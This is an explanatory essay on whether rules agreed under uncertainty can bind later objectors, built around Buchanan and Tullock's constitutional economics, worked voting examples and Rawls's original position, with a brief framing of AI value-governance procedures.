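# Whether rules agreed before people know their future position can bind those who later object

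## The argument in four steps

In political philosophy, social contract theory traces the authority of rules to agreement among the people who live under them. One family of arguments within it depends on when people agree. People who choose a rule before they know whether it will help or hurt them have little reason to tilt it in their own favour, so the rule they choose is fair, and others may hold them to it even when they lose by it. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed one of the argument's two main forms in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). The other comes from the economist John Harsanyi, in papers of the 1950s, and the philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

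*Magna Carta Club*, a blog post on the economics site Econlib, describes accident law as Buchanan's "standard example". A person may know a great deal about herself and still not know whether she will cause an accident or suffer one. In an invented country, all 100,000 adults both walk and drive. Careful drivers injure 100 pedestrians a year, and each injury costs $50,000. Under a fault rule, a driver who took proper care owes nothing and the pedestrian bears the loss. Under a strict rule, the driver pays for the injury whether careful or not, plus $10,000 in legal fees per claim.

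Nobody knows who will be in next year's accidents. Each adult has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the pedestrian and the same chance of being the driver, so the fault rule costs each of them $50 a year on average and the strict rule $60. If nothing else matters to them, they all vote for the fault rule. A year later a careful driver hits one of those voters, Marta. She is $50,000 poorer, and under the strict rule she would have lost nothing. Defenders of the argument tell her that she has no complaint, and they get there in four steps:

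1. The choosers cannot tell whom the rule will favour.
2. So each of them judges it impartially, as a rule for anybody.
3. So all of them accept it.
4. Whoever accepted a fair procedure has no complaint against its result, and the others may enforce the rule on those who lose by it.

### How the steps connect

Whether the choosers are uncertain depends on what they are choosing. In a vote on one bridge, the winners on both banks are easy to identify. A rule for deciding about all future bridges is harder to exploit, because it covers many cases and lasts a long time. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the sixth chapter of their book, which Econlib publishes online, Buchanan and Tullock argue that a person who cannot predict whether he will be in the winning or losing coalition on a given issue will assume that he will sometimes be in each. He then has no separate interest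 to protect. They call the choice of rules for making later decisions the constitutional stage. It includes choosing how large a majority a tax needs, where each person weighs the harm that others' votes may do him against the trouble of reaching agreement, but not voting on any particular tax. *The State Is Us (Perhaps), But Beware of It!*, Lemieux's review of the book, uses the phrase "in-period politics" for everything that comes after the constitutional stage.

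Step 2 does not require the choosers to be benevolent. Uncertainty about their future positions is enough to make a selfish choice coincide with an impartial one. Buchanan and Tullock borrow a comparison from the economist Rutledge Vining, in which players discuss the rules before a game starts. None of them can foresee which rule will help them in a particular play, so each does best by looking for the rules that make the game most interesting for the average player. This impartiality lasts only as long as the uncertainty. Once Marta is in hospital, she has every reason to prefer the strict rule, so the argument needs a further claim that her earlier choice still binds her.

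Step 3 moves from "each" to "all", but voters may still disagree about facts. Suppose some think the strict rule would make drivers so much more careful that injuries would fall from 100 a year to 80. They would then expect the strict rule to cost each adult $48 on average, and they would vote for it. Buchanan and Tullock treat such differences as conflicts of opinion about how rules work, which discussion and evidence can narrow, rather than conflicts of interest, which discussion cannot remove so easily. If the voters still disagree, some rule has to combine their votes, somebody has to choose that rule, and so on. Buchanan and Tullock set this regress aside and assume that the rule at this ultimate stage is unanimity.

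It is not settled whether everyone must expect to gain from each clause of a constitution or only from the constitution as a whole. A reader of *Magna Carta Club* suggested that one clause might favour barons and another townsmen, with everyone gaining overall. *Magna Carta Club* answers that Buchanan would resist this reading because trading one clause against another is too much like ordinary legislative bargaining, and that on his view everyone or almost everyone should reasonably expect to gain from each provision. The difference matters to someone who later loses under one clause, because if only the whole constitution had to be acceptable, she could have known from the start that the clause would hurt her.

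Steps 1 to 3 predict what people in a certain position would do. Step 4 is a moral claim about what others may do to them afterwards, and most of the philosophical dispute is about it. The claim has intuitive appeal. The legal scholar Leo Katz opens *The Assumption of Risk Argument* (1990) with a person who buys a lottery ticket and loses: "You are sorry, but you wouldn't dream of complaining." He then asks why people do feel entitled to complain in certain other cases where they took a risk. Step 4 also combines two claims, that people have no complaint about the outcome and that others may enforce it, and the first can be true without the second. A man who loses a bet with friends may have no complaint about losing, but it takes a further argument to show that the friends may take the money out of his wallet.

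Step 4 tries to close the gap between two ways of judging a rule, which philosophers and economists call ex ante and ex post. An ex ante judgement considers people's prospects before the outcome is known, while an ex post judgement considers what each person ends up with. The fault rule was worth $10 a year to Marta ex ante but cost her $50,000 ex post. Defenders of step 4 hold that the ex ante judgement decides whether she has been wronged.

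### Legitimacy, justice and stability

The second half of step 4 is a claim about legitimacy, meaning the standing that makes it permissible to enforce a rule on people who reject it. The word has other senses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the sociologist Max Weber used it descriptively, calling a regime legitimate when its people believe in its authority, whether from tradition, faith in a leader or trust in its legality. In normative accounts, legitimacy depends on whether the regime's power, or its claim to rule, is justified. The argument needs a normative sense, because Marta's belief in the fault rule would not show that anyone may impose it on her once she stops believing in it.

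Justice concerns whether the rule treats people as it should. Stability concerns whether people go on complying with it. In the accident case, all of these can diverge. Suppose that the country adopted the fault rule by a procedure everyone accepted, but the rule leaves its poorest pedestrians destitute. Many people would call it unjust and still think that the courts may apply it. Suppose instead that a general seizes power and decrees that the treasury will compensate every injured pedestrian in full. The decree may be just, but he had no standing to issue it. Either rule might last or collapse. The general's soldiers could enforce his decree for decades, while juries under the fault rule could find carelessness whenever the victim is poor, until the rule no longer decides cases.

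Philosophers disagree about how separate legitimacy and justice are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls holds that legitimacy makes weaker demands than justice, so institutions can be legitimate but unjust, while just institutions are always legitimate. He would therefore have to find some injustice in the general's regime. For Philip Pettit, a theorist of republican freedom, a state is just if the order it imposes promotes its citizens' freedom from domination, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way, so it can be either one without the other. Weber, who was interested in stability, thought that belief in an order's legitimacy produces more regular conduct than self-interest or habit does, so a rule may last because people think it legitimate, whether or not they are right.

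### Real agreement and imagined agreement

"All accept it" can refer to actual or hypothetical consent. Actual consent is agreement that people gave, by signing, voting or, on some accounts, taking part. Hypothetical consent is agreement that they would have given under stated conditions. If Marta voted for the fault rule, step 4 can rest on her vote, much as a creditor's claim rests on a promise. If she was abroad on polling day, her neighbours can say only that she would have voted for it. That may be good evidence that the rule was reasonable for someone in her position, but whether it can bind her as an actual vote would is a long-running dispute.

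In the seventeenth century, John Locke based political authority on actual consent. He argued that nobody comes under another's political power "without his own consent", and that anyone who consents, expressly or tacitly, must obey the laws. Rawls, in his lectures on Locke, separated the "originating consent" that sets up a government from the "joining consent" of those who come under it later. Locke did not think consent was sufficient, because he held that an authority that suspends natural law is illegitimate whatever people agreed to.

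The two main versions of the four-step argument differ in how they make the choosers uncertain. Buchanan and Tullock rely on what later writers call a veil of uncertainty, which is people's real inability to foresee how a lasting, general rule will affect them. Harsanyi and Rawls rely on a veil of ignorance, an imagined condition in which the choosers do not know who they are or, in Rawls's version, what they value. Rawls calls this imagined setting the original position. An essay in Liberty Fund's online forum *Liberty Matters* (2013) describes both Rawls and Buchanan as constructivists, who think that rules have authority because people choose them under fair conditions, but who disagree about what makes the conditions fair. Rawls would have a king choose rules as if he did not know that he was king. Buchanan, according to *Magna Carta Club*, lets the king keep everything he knows and looks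 for rules from which he and his subjects can all expect to gain. The king's real uncertainty may be slight, in which case step 1 fails. A theorist can imagine the king as ignorant as the argument requires, but no actual king has agreed to rules under that condition.

In practice, defenders of the argument do not always pair real uncertainty with actual agreement. Lemieux grants that nobody ever signed Buchanan and Tullock's unanimous contract but says this is no objection, because the contract is a conceptual way of saying that all members of a society need to agree on its fundamental rules. A defender who says this has moved some way towards hypothetical consent.

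### Who might object later

When people object to a rule after it has gone against them, how strongly the argument applies to them depends on what part, if any, they had in adopting the rule.

Marta is a dissenter who agreed to the rule. Since she cannot deny this, her main target is step 4. She may say that by accepting a risk she did not give up the right to complain about a ruinous result. She may also dispute step 1. If it turns out that a drivers' association had privately worked out which districts the accidents would fall in, then some of the choosers were not uncertain, and the procedure was not the one she thought she was accepting.

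A dissenter who refused can attack step 3, since not everyone accepted. What else he can dispute depends on why he refused. Consider a resident whose eyesight bars him from driving. He faces the pedestrian's risk and never the driver's, so the fault rule costs him $50 a year on average, the strict rule costs him nothing, and step 1 is false of him. Buchanan and Tullock accept a large-scale version of this point. They say their analysis has little relevance to a society split into classes or ethnic groups that form predictable coalitions, where one coalition has a clear advantage when the rules are chosen. They add that some movement between groups is enough to keep coalitions temporary. Another voter might drive as much as everybody else and still refuse, because she thinks that whoever brings a car onto the road should pay for what it does. She is uncertain about her future and may be impartial,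 but she disputes the inference from impartial judgement to agreement.

Requiring unanimity gives both refusers a veto. Without that veto, someone else has to judge whether the procedure was good enough to bind them. Liberty Fund's *Consent, Legitimacy, and Risk*, a later contribution to a *Liberty Matters* exchange, raises this objection to a fellow contributor's claim that a constitution can be legitimate without unanimous consent if its procedures adequately assure just laws. Under universal consent, each person decides for herself whether the procedures are reliable, and anyone who doubts them can refuse.

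A dissenter may never have been asked because she was a child, a foreigner, a member of an excluded group or not yet born when the rules were agreed. Step 3 is factually false of her, and step 4 does not apply to her because it covers only those who accepted. She can also question step 1. The voters did not know which of them would be hit by a car, but they knew they were adults living at the time, and a rule can favour such people at the expense of those who come later. The Liberty Fund essay compares government to a sausage-maker. A customer who chooses a sausage-maker whose methods are worth the risk of a stomachache may be morally bound to put up with one. The essay reaches a much less confident conclusion about people who never had the chance to refuse the risky procedures their governments subject them to. To argue that such people are bound, a defender usually appeals to hypothetical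 consent, which makes step 3 a conjecture about what they would have said.

### The question for AI

This bears on the choice of a value procedure for artificial intelligence, meaning a rule for deciding whose values an AI system serves and who may change that choice. A value procedure differs from the values themselves roughly as an electoral law differs from a party's programme. One example would be a requirement that two thirds of an elected assembly approve any change to the principles a system follows. *Legitimacy*, in the Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy, explains that legitimacy applies to governance in all its forms, from a local municipality to an international agency, so a value procedure can raise the question even if it does not belong to a state.

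Some writers want governments and companies to make agreements about advanced AI early, before anyone can tell who will come out ahead. This resembles step 1, on a larger scale and perhaps for much longer. Could a value procedure adopted now still bind a company that signed it, a government that refused to, and people who were never asked because they had not been born?

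## Buchanan and Tullock: real uncertainty and unanimous agreement

Someone who accepts majority rule knows that she will lose some votes, so a theory of agreement has to explain why she would not insist on a veto over everything instead. Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *The Calculus of Consent*, argue that a person will agree in advance to a rule that she knows will sometimes hurt her if she expects to gain more from having the rule than she loses by it. The individual in their models may be an egoist, an altruist or a mixture of the two. They assume only that people want different things for reasons other than ignorance, so that better information would not make voting unnecessary.

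### The cost of being outvoted and the cost of agreeing

*The Calculus of Consent* divides the expected cost of any human activity into two parts. External costs are those a person expects to bear from other people's actions, over which she has no direct control. Decision-making costs are those she expects to bear from taking part herself, and in politics they are mostly the time and effort of reaching agreement. The usual example of an external cost is a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbours' laundry. Buchanan and Tullock point out that a tax other people vote through against her will is just as much an external cost to her.

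External costs fall as a rule requires more votes. Suppose any resident of a town could order repairs to any street, and property tax rose automatically to pay for them. Each resident would compare the full benefit of a smooth road outside her own house with her small share of the bill, and the town would repair far too many roads. Each resident would expect fewer decisions against her interest if two people had to agree, and fewer still if three did. External costs reach zero only when everyone must agree, because each resident can then block anything that harms her.

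Decision-making costs instead rise as more votes are required, and they rise steeply near unanimity. When a proposal needs 51 votes out of 100 and one voter demands exorbitant terms, the others can turn to somebody else. When it needs all 100, nobody can be replaced, so each voter can try to take the whole gain in return for her consent. Buchanan and Tullock think that in large groups the cost of bargaining under unanimity might approach infinity, if one counts the bargains that people never strike. The person choosing a rule adds the two costs together for each possible rule and prefers the one with the lowest total.

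The rule she would choose depends on the subject. In the chapter on constitutions that Econlib reproduces, Buchanan and Tullock contrast decisions about property rights with the ordinary work of government. A collective decision to change what she may do with her land could ruin her, so she will want something close to a veto, and without one she may prefer to leave the matter in private hands. She has less to fear from losing a vote on police protection, fire hazards or mosquito control, so she will accept a looser rule. This reasoning does not favour a simple majority. Buchanan and Tullock see little difference between 51 per cent and 49 per cent unless one of the two costs changes sharply at the halfway mark, and they put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks it does.

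### A village of 100 voters

Suppose that 100 villagers must choose how many votes a measure will need. Each measure passes with the smallest number of votes the rule allows, and each supporter gains 10 while each opponent loses 15. Reaching a decision costs every villager 0.5 if the rule requires 51 votes, 1 if it requires 67, 7 if it requires 90 and 12 if it requires all 100. At the constitutional stage, a villager cannot tell which measures will come up, and she thinks she is equally likely to be any of the 100.

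| Votes required | Chance of being a supporter | Expected value of a measure | Decision costs | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 51% | −2.25 | 0.5 | −2.75 |
| 67 | 67% | 1.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 90 | 90% | 7.50 | 7 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 100% | 10.00 | 12 | −2.00 |

Under the 67-vote rule she has a 67 per cent chance of gaining 10 and a 33 per cent chance of losing 15, so she can expect 6.70 − 4.95 = 1.75. Deciding uses up 1 of that, which leaves 0.75. She and the other 99 villagers all choose this rule because they are in the same position. She would get 0 if the village decided nothing collectively, so she would also accept a 90-vote rule, but she would prefer no collective decision to a 51-vote or a 100-vote rule. This is why Buchanan and Tullock hold that nobody can sensibly say whether government should take on an activity before knowing what voting rule will apply to it.

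The 51-vote rule does badly because it lets through measures that do more harm than good. With 51 supporters, the winners gain a total of 510 and the losers lose 735. Gains exceed losses only when a measure has more than 60 supporters. The figures can be put in Buchanan and Tullock's terms by measuring how far each result falls short of the 10 that she would get by always being a supporter. External costs are then 12.25, 8.25, 2.50 and 0 for the four rules. Adding decision costs gives totals of 12.75, 9.25, 9.50 and 12, so the 67-vote rule has the lowest total.

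All this changes if everyone can foresee who will lose. Say that 20 of the villagers belong to a religious minority whose members always vote together, and that the other 80 supply every winning coalition. Under the 51-vote and 67-vote rules, each member of the minority loses 15 on every measure, before decision costs, because he is never on the winning side. Someone in the larger group is now among the 67 supporters about 84 per cent of the time, and the 67-vote rule is worth about 4.94 to her. The average over the whole village is still 0.75, but the 80 would vote for the rule eagerly and the 20 would refuse it.

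A member of the minority would accept only a rule that gives his group a veto. The 90-vote rule does, because the 80 need ten of the twenty to pass a measure. It protects him only while the group holds together, since the majority could buy ten votes and leave the other ten villagers to bear the loss. The rule may also cost the village too much. If all 80 supported a measure and paid the twenty full compensation, 800 − 300 = 500 would be left, or 5 a head, but deciding under the 90-vote rule costs 7 a head, so the village would do better to pass nothing.

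Buchanan and Tullock see the same problem in *The Costs of Decision-Making*, chapter 8 of their book. In a sharply divided community, rules near unanimity make agreement too hard to reach, yet people refuse anything looser because they fear what the others may do to them. Buchanan and Tullock advise such communities to decide fewer things collectively. They suggest that India, Switzerland and the United States should leave to private arrangements many activities that Sweden, with its relatively homogeneous population, can reasonably run through government. This helps a minority that fears taxation or confiscation, but it does much less for one that needs government to act, for instance to stop private employers from refusing to hire its members.

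### Unanimity for rules but not for every vote

If reaching agreement took no time or effort, nobody would accept less than unanimity on any question. Only these decision-making costs make it sensible to give up the protection of unanimity. In their seventh chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock call majority rule at best one practical expedient among many.

Buchanan and Tullock keep unanimity as the standard for choosing the voting rules themselves. A villager who does not know which side she will be on can compare her gains in the votes she will win with her losses in the votes she will lose. She does not have to weigh her losses against somebody else's gains, which many economists think cannot be done objectively. Every other villager can make the same comparison, so all 100 may agree to let 67 of them bind the rest. Buchanan and Tullock add in a note that sharp differences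 in what people value could still prevent agreement.

Buchanan and Tullock also use unanimity to test whether a change is an improvement. The economist Vilfredo Pareto's criterion counts a change as an improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, and they treat a person's own vote as the evidence of how it affects her. In the smoking factory example, if the neighbours really lose more from the smoke than it would cost to remove, some scheme exists that everyone would vote for, such as a tax on the neighbours that pays the factory to install the equipment. If no scheme could win every vote, even with free bargaining, they conclude that the supposed harm was only apparent. On this view, an economist's claim that a policy would benefit everybody is a hypothesis, and a vote against the policy is evidence against the hypothesis.

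A measure can fail this test even when the voters unanimously chose the rule that let it pass. When a measure passes with 67 votes, 33 villagers lose 15 each and nobody compensates them. Buchanan and Tullock accept this because requiring everyone's consent to every measure would cost more than the bad measures do. The 33 would be right that the measure was no improvement by Pareto's standard, but they accepted the risk of such measures when they chose the rule.

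### Why general and lasting rules hide their losers

How uncertain people are about their future positions depends partly on the design of the rule. Brennan and Buchanan (1985), in *The Reason of Rules*, illustrate this with a dairy farmer. He will almost certainly oppose a cut in the support price of milk, because he knows it will make him poorer. He might still favour a rule that ended political interference with all prices, since he cannot easily tell how he would fare once the prices of everything he buys and sells had changed.

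A rule's duration has a similar effect. A balanced-budget rule for a single year would in effect be a decision about that year's budget, and people could see whom it hurt. If the rule is to last for decades, a voter has to guess what she will earn, what she will need from the state and what her children will owe. A delay before the rule takes effect adds to the uncertainty. Brennan and Buchanan think everyone could conceivably accept a progressive income tax that starts some years after the vote, because each person could then decide how much to earn knowing the rate. They contrast this with a tax on wealth that people have already accumulated, which changes the terms of choices made under other rules and could never win everyone's consent.

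Buchanan gives a historical example of reform by general principle in "Beyond Pragmatism", chapter 10 of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). He credits Adam Smith with attacking the whole system of trade restrictions instead of one restriction after another, and thinks Smith and his allies could not have succeeded policy by policy.

Uncertain people still care how bad the worst outcome is, so they may not choose the rule with the highest average. Suppose a community proposed to draw one citizen by lot and let him decide who goes to prison and for how long. Brennan and Buchanan expect almost everybody to reject the idea, because the possible losses far exceed the possible gains. People who cannot foresee their positions will tend to choose rules whose results they could accept wherever they ended up. In the village, a cautious voter might therefore choose the 90-vote rule over the 67-vote rule,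 giving up an average of 0.25 to cut her chance of losing 15 from 33 per cent to 10 per cent.

Brennan and Buchanan call this veil partial and say that careful design can bring it close to a complete veil, equivalent to the one Rawls imagines, but can never make it complete. Generality and duration hide only those positions that can change. A villager who may be rich or poor in twenty years is less certain of her interests under a twenty-year rule than under a one-year rule, but for a member of the permanent minority, a longer rule means a longer run of losses. He could calculate on the day of the vote that he would lose 750, before decision costs, over fifty measures under the 67-vote rule.

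### From agreed rules to just conduct

Brennan and Buchanan define just conduct as behaviour that does not violate rules to which a person has given prior consent. Justice therefore depends on agreement, whereas most philosophers judge rules by some independent standard of justice. They argue that consent amounts to a promise. Other people rely on it when they decide how to act, and someone who breaks the rule treats them in a way that they do not deserve. If the judges of a race gave first prize to the runner who finished fourth, the fastest runner could complain of injustice because everyone had entered on the understanding that the fastest would win.

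This supplies some of the argument for holding losers to a rule. When Marta, the injured pedestrian in the accident example, voted for the fault rule, she promised the other voters to abide by it, and an agreement on rules normally includes an agreement on how to enforce them. Accepting a penalty would not release her from that promise. Brennan and Buchanan compare an American football player who punches an opponent. His team loses fifteen yards, but the penalty does not make the punch acceptable. In his Econlib review of *The Limits of Liberty*, Lemieux quotes Buchanan as saying that it is "inconsistent and self-contradictory" for people in Marta's position, who accepted the limits at the constitutional stage, to claim that authorised collective decisions violate their rights.

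A promise binds only if the person gave it voluntarily. Someone who promises a robber a million dollars to save his life need not pay, and a starving man who agrees to run terrible risks for a crust of bread may not be fully bound. Brennan and Buchanan go no further, because they do not want the test of voluntariness to depend on an independent theory of justice. They hold that unequal bargaining power does not void an agreement, just as one partner's better prospects do not void a marriage. They also argue that coercion becomes less of a problem as rules become more abstract, because people who have no idea where they will end up have no separate interests to protect and therefore no reason to coerce each other.

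Their account extends to rules that change during play. Suppose B is about to serve at 4–5 down in the last set of a tennis match when the umpire announces that the net will go up by a foot. If the umpire decided this himself, B can complain. But if the sport's governing body made the change under its own procedures, which the players accepted by entering, B may hate the result and still have no claim of injustice, even if nobody warned him. Brennan and Buchanan say the same of people who buy New York taxi licences and lose money when the city issues more. The loss is not unjust if the government followed accepted rules about how it may act.

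Higher rules give little protection when they permit almost anything. Brennan and Buchanan admit that modern governments seem able to allocate public money more or less as they choose, and that such a government "simply cannot" violate principles of justice. A permanent minority that lost its share of every budget could then have no complaint of injustice, provided that it had agreed to the system. It is therefore crucial whether the minority had agreed. Brennan and Buchanan find purely hypothetical consent unpersuasive, because they do not see how a promise that someone never made can bind him. They do accept tacit consent, and their clearest case is a person who joins a poker game that he could have stayed out of. Most citizens are born into what Brennan and Buchanan call "the only game in town". Even there, they suggest, people may count as consenting to rules that a community has long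 observed, since others have come to rely on them. On that view the minority would owe obedience to a system that it had no real chance to refuse, though its members could still press for different rules. This fits poorly with the requirement that a promise be voluntary.

### What people would accept if they renegotiated now

Buchanan had already addressed the problem of inherited rules in *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, the fifth chapter of *The Limits of Liberty*. He grants that people who did not make an agreement may feel no duty of honour to keep it, and that it may matter little if their ancestors made it. He therefore proposes that each person compare her position under the existing rules with what she could expect if everyone renegotiated them today. If her position falls within the range of these "renegotiation expectations", she is more likely to comply willingly, and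 the rules have a claim on her even though she never agreed to them.

What she can expect depends on what would happen if the talks failed. Buchanan imagines two people, A and B, who live without law. After what each spends on stealing and guarding against theft, A has 10 units of goods and B has 2. They agree to disarm, and each gains 5 units, leaving A with 15 and B with 7. Some years later, A comes to believe that they are now equally strong and that each would end up with 6 without law. By his estimate, the agreement gives B only 1 unit more than he could get by fighting, while A gets 9 more. A therefore has good reason to worry that B will stop respecting the agreement, and he may willingly accept a new division of 13 for himself and 9 for B.

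In a large society, the danger comes through state officials, who become less willing to punish violations as the existing division departs further from what people could get without it. Buchanan gives the example of a founding generation in which 0.001 per cent of behaviour breaks the agreed rules. Their sons inherit the rules without having promised anything, and some could expect better terms in a new negotiation. With the same spending on enforcement, the share might rise to 0.01 per cent. The community can respond by spending more on punishment or by revising the terms.

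This test needs no uncertainty, so it applies directly to rules whose losers everyone can already identify. A rule fails if its losers could expect a good deal more from new talks, and those who gain from it would then be prudent to make concessions. It passes if the losers are too weak to expect that. If A had still believed that life without law would give him 10 and B only 2, he would have had no reason to change the division of 15 for himself and 7 for B, however unfair B thought it. The veil of uncertainty keeps people from using their particular advantages because they cannot foresee them, but in renegotiation they know their advantages and bargain with them. The 67-vote rule might therefore pass or fail depending on how much trouble the twenty villagers could cause.

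Buchanan also relaxes the demand for unanimity. He writes that a government earns legitimacy by keeping people's claims within the range of what they could reasonably expect from renegotiation, "at least for most members of the community". A minority of 20 in 100 could therefore fall outside that range without affecting the government's legitimacy. He also accepts that the favoured may not give way. If they control the government, they may think themselves safe, and he concedes that a sufficiently determined state can maintain almost any set of rights. The state then becomes the enforcing agent of a coalition, and he expects disorder or revolution to follow sooner or later. This forecast about stability does not show that the losers were entitled to better terms. That would take a moral argument, which Buchanan deliberately avoids because he wants to derive the social order from self-interest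 without appealing to outside standards of justice.

### Vetoes over change

Buchanan acknowledged that requiring unanimity lets anyone who profits from the present rules block their replacement, however he came by his advantage. Brennan and Buchanan discuss land reform in a poor country where everybody agrees that breaking up the large estates would raise national output. There must then be some package of reform and compensation that would leave everyone better off, landowners included. But the landless may refuse to pay for it because they think the owners had no right to the land in the first place. Suppose the reform is worth 100 and the owners would lose 60. A payment of 70 would leave everyone ahead, but people whose grandparents lost the land by force may reasonably object to buying it back.

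In *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, Buchanan replies that "We start from here", so any proposal for change has to begin with the existing rules, whatever their history. He denies that this is a defence of those rules, and says that almost anyone would privately prefer some alternative. He asks who would have the right to impose a change on those who object, and where that right would come from. In *Beyond Pragmatism* he adds that people who impose new rules on others invite a counter-revolution, and he limits what he calls constitutional revolution to changes that all members of the community might conceptually accept.

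The economist Peter Boettke, in a Liberty Fund exchange, goes further and argues that Buchanan gives the status quo no normative weight. On his reading, it is only a starting point for analysis, and the agreements people reach from it carry no normative weight either. This answers the charge of conservatism, but if such agreements have no moral force, they cannot justify holding losers to them. His reading also fits badly with *The Reason of Rules*, where agreement creates the duty to comply.

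So the reply shows that improvement by consent is often possible, and that reformers who use coercion need a justification of their own. But the starting point still determines what people must concede to win others' consent. Buchanan insists that we evaluate the status quo as if it were legitimate, regardless of past violations, and people whose losses come from those violations have no reason to accept this.

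### Hold-outs

A veto also tempts people to demand payment for consent they would otherwise give for nothing. Buchanan and Tullock's account of bargaining explains why, and they accept departures from unanimity in later votes largely for this reason. In some towns, owners of nearby property can block a zoning change if 20 per cent of them object. An owner who holds out for a large payment risks having too few neighbours join him, so he is more likely to accept a reasonable offer. This remedy is not available at the constitutional stage if everyone must agree there.

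Brennan and Buchanan answer that a rule applies to everybody on the same terms. A seller haggling over apples can hope for a better price than the next seller gets, but someone haggling over a constitution cannot win a special clause for himself if every clause has to be general. Uncertainty also helps, since a person who does not know what would favour him does not know what to hold out for. Econlib's *Can a Constitution Limit the State* also argues that each person knows he will get none of the benefits of a peaceful society unless everybody agrees, which limits how long he will refuse.

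These replies work better for small groups than for large ones. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock observe that in a two-person bargain each party knows that his refusal alone would ruin the deal. With three parties, each depends on two others, feels less responsible for the outcome and becomes more reluctant to concede. The problem gets worse as the group grows.

Relying on uniform terms raises a further problem. When some people can foresee that a reform will hurt them, Brennan and Buchanan recommend side payments and compensation to win their agreement. But if a community is ready to pay objectors, everyone has a reason to object. A villager may say that a new rule would cost him 15 when he expects to lose only 5, and nobody else can check. If the community refuses to pay anyone, it discourages bluffing but leaves the member of the permanent minority, whose loss is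 real, with only his veto.

### Everyone, or everyone who joins

Any group can reach unanimity by leaving out those who disagree. The 80 villagers could form an association, adopt the 67-vote rule unanimously, and go on passing measures that cost the other 20 villagers 15 each. Whether this counts as unanimous agreement depends on whose agreement is required.

Brennan and Buchanan hold that everyone who is to belong to the affected group must accept the terms. If some people made an agreement and then imposed it on others, that would destroy the legitimacy of the whole construction. The village association could therefore bind its own members but would have no claim on the twenty. But Brennan and Buchanan treat a foreigner's choice to settle in a country as tacit agreement to the rules already in force there.

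The theory is less strict about where to draw the boundary of the group. *The Costs of Decision-Making* treats this as another constitutional choice, made by comparing costs. A family's decisions about its children's schooling affect its neighbours most, then the municipality, then the rest of the state, and a family in Oregon even has a remote effect on one in North Carolina. Buchanan and Tullock would enlarge the group as long as the harm its members expect from outsiders exceeds the extra cost of including them. Because this calculation leaves out how members affect outsiders, members can rationally exclude people affected by their decisions from voting on the rules.

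Buchanan and Tullock also rely on the possibility of leaving. If several communities run the same services in different ways, a person whose community keeps deciding against him can move, so his losses cannot exceed the cost of moving. For the twenty villagers, a neighbouring village with better rules might be worth more than a veto at home. But this protection depends on how good the alternatives are, and Buchanan and Tullock assume for most of their analysis that people cannot move. Moving also helps little against measures that affect the next village too.

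## Rawls and Harsanyi: choosing without knowing who one is

Buchanan and Tullock's twenty villagers refuse the 67-vote rule because they know that they belong to the minority. Rawls and Harsanyi would have each villager choose as if she did not know whether she belonged to it. If she thinks she is equally likely to be any of the 100, the rule is worth 0.75 per measure to her, the village average, and she accepts it. If she looks only at the worst place she might occupy, she sees a loss of 16 on every measure, including the cost of deciding, and would rather the village decided nothing collectively. Her ignorance removes the conflict of interest between the 80 and the 20, but it does not settle how she should weigh the losses of the 20 against the gains of the 80, and Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about that.

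### What the parties know

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), Rawls imagines people, whom he calls the parties, choosing principles for the basic structure of society, meaning its constitution and its main economic and social arrangements. No party knows her class or wealth, how strong or clever she is, whether she is cautious or reckless, which generation she belongs to, or whether her society is rich or poor. She does know general facts about politics, economics and psychology.

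She also does not know her own conception of the good, meaning what she thinks makes a life worth living, including her religion. Real uncertainty seldom goes this far. A villager may have no idea whether she will be rich in twenty years, but she usually has a fair idea of which faith she will hold. Rawls wants to stop people from tailoring principles to their own case. He says that a man who knew he was wealthy might propose that taxes for welfare are unjust, and a man who knew he was poor would most likely propose the opposite. Someone who knew she belonged to the largest church could likewise tailor principles of religious freedom to favor it.

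A person without aims seems to have no basis for choosing anything, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* reports that several critics make this objection. Rawls answers that the parties know they want what he calls primary social goods, such as liberties, opportunities, income and the social conditions of self-respect, because these help people pursue almost any aim. Anyone who later finds that her religion forbids wealth can decline it. This answer works less well for someone whose faith requires the state to suppress heresy. She gains little from more religious liberty, and she may complain that the parties chose without knowing what mattered most to her.

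Since the parties all have the same information and reason in the same way, whatever convinces one of them convinces the rest. Rawls says we can treat the agreement as the choice of one person picked at random. So nobody in the original position holds out against the agreement, but nobody bargains over it either.

Rawls finds one gap in this arrangement. The parties know that they are all alive at the same time, so even without knowing which generation they belong to, they could agree to save nothing for later ones. In the first edition, he closes the gap by assuming that the parties care about their descendants. In the revised edition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they must also assume that earlier generations followed whatever principle they choose. Later generations, who can never be asked, therefore rely on assumptions that Rawls adds to the veil for their protection.

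### Why the choice is final, and why it counts

The parties choose their principles once and for all. Rawls describes these principles as the final court of appeal, so nobody can later invoke custom, existing law or self-interest against them. Each party has already taken her interests into account as well as she could, and she cannot "count them a second time" because she dislikes the result. The parties choose a constitution and then a legislature, in imagination, only after settling the principles. The voting rules with which Buchanan and Tullock begin therefore come later and have to fit the principles already chosen.

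Brennan and Buchanan explain the force of an agreement by treating it as a promise. Rawls cannot do this, because nobody has ever made the agreement he describes, and he asks why anyone should take an interest in it. He answers that we already accept the conditions of the original position, or that philosophical reflection might persuade us to. Most people think it unfair to argue for a principle merely because it suits one's own fortune, and the veil is a vivid way of ruling out such arguments. Anyone can enter the original position at any time by arguing under its restrictions. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, the imagined agreement helps people work out what their existing convictions commit them to, and gives nobody new duties. Defenders of Rawls use the same point to answer the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's complaint that a hypothetical contract binds nobody.

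Rawls tests this view by imagining a slaveholder who tells his slaves that slavery produces the greatest average happiness in their society, and that in the original position he would have chosen to maximise average happiness even at the risk of turning out to be a slave. Rawls thinks the slaves would be mistaken to reply that nobody ever ran that risk, a mistake he admits making himself in an earlier paper. A theorist who relies on imagined agreement cannot demand real risk-taking whenever he dislikes a conclusion. The slaves have to show that the parties in the original position would reject the slaveholder's principle.

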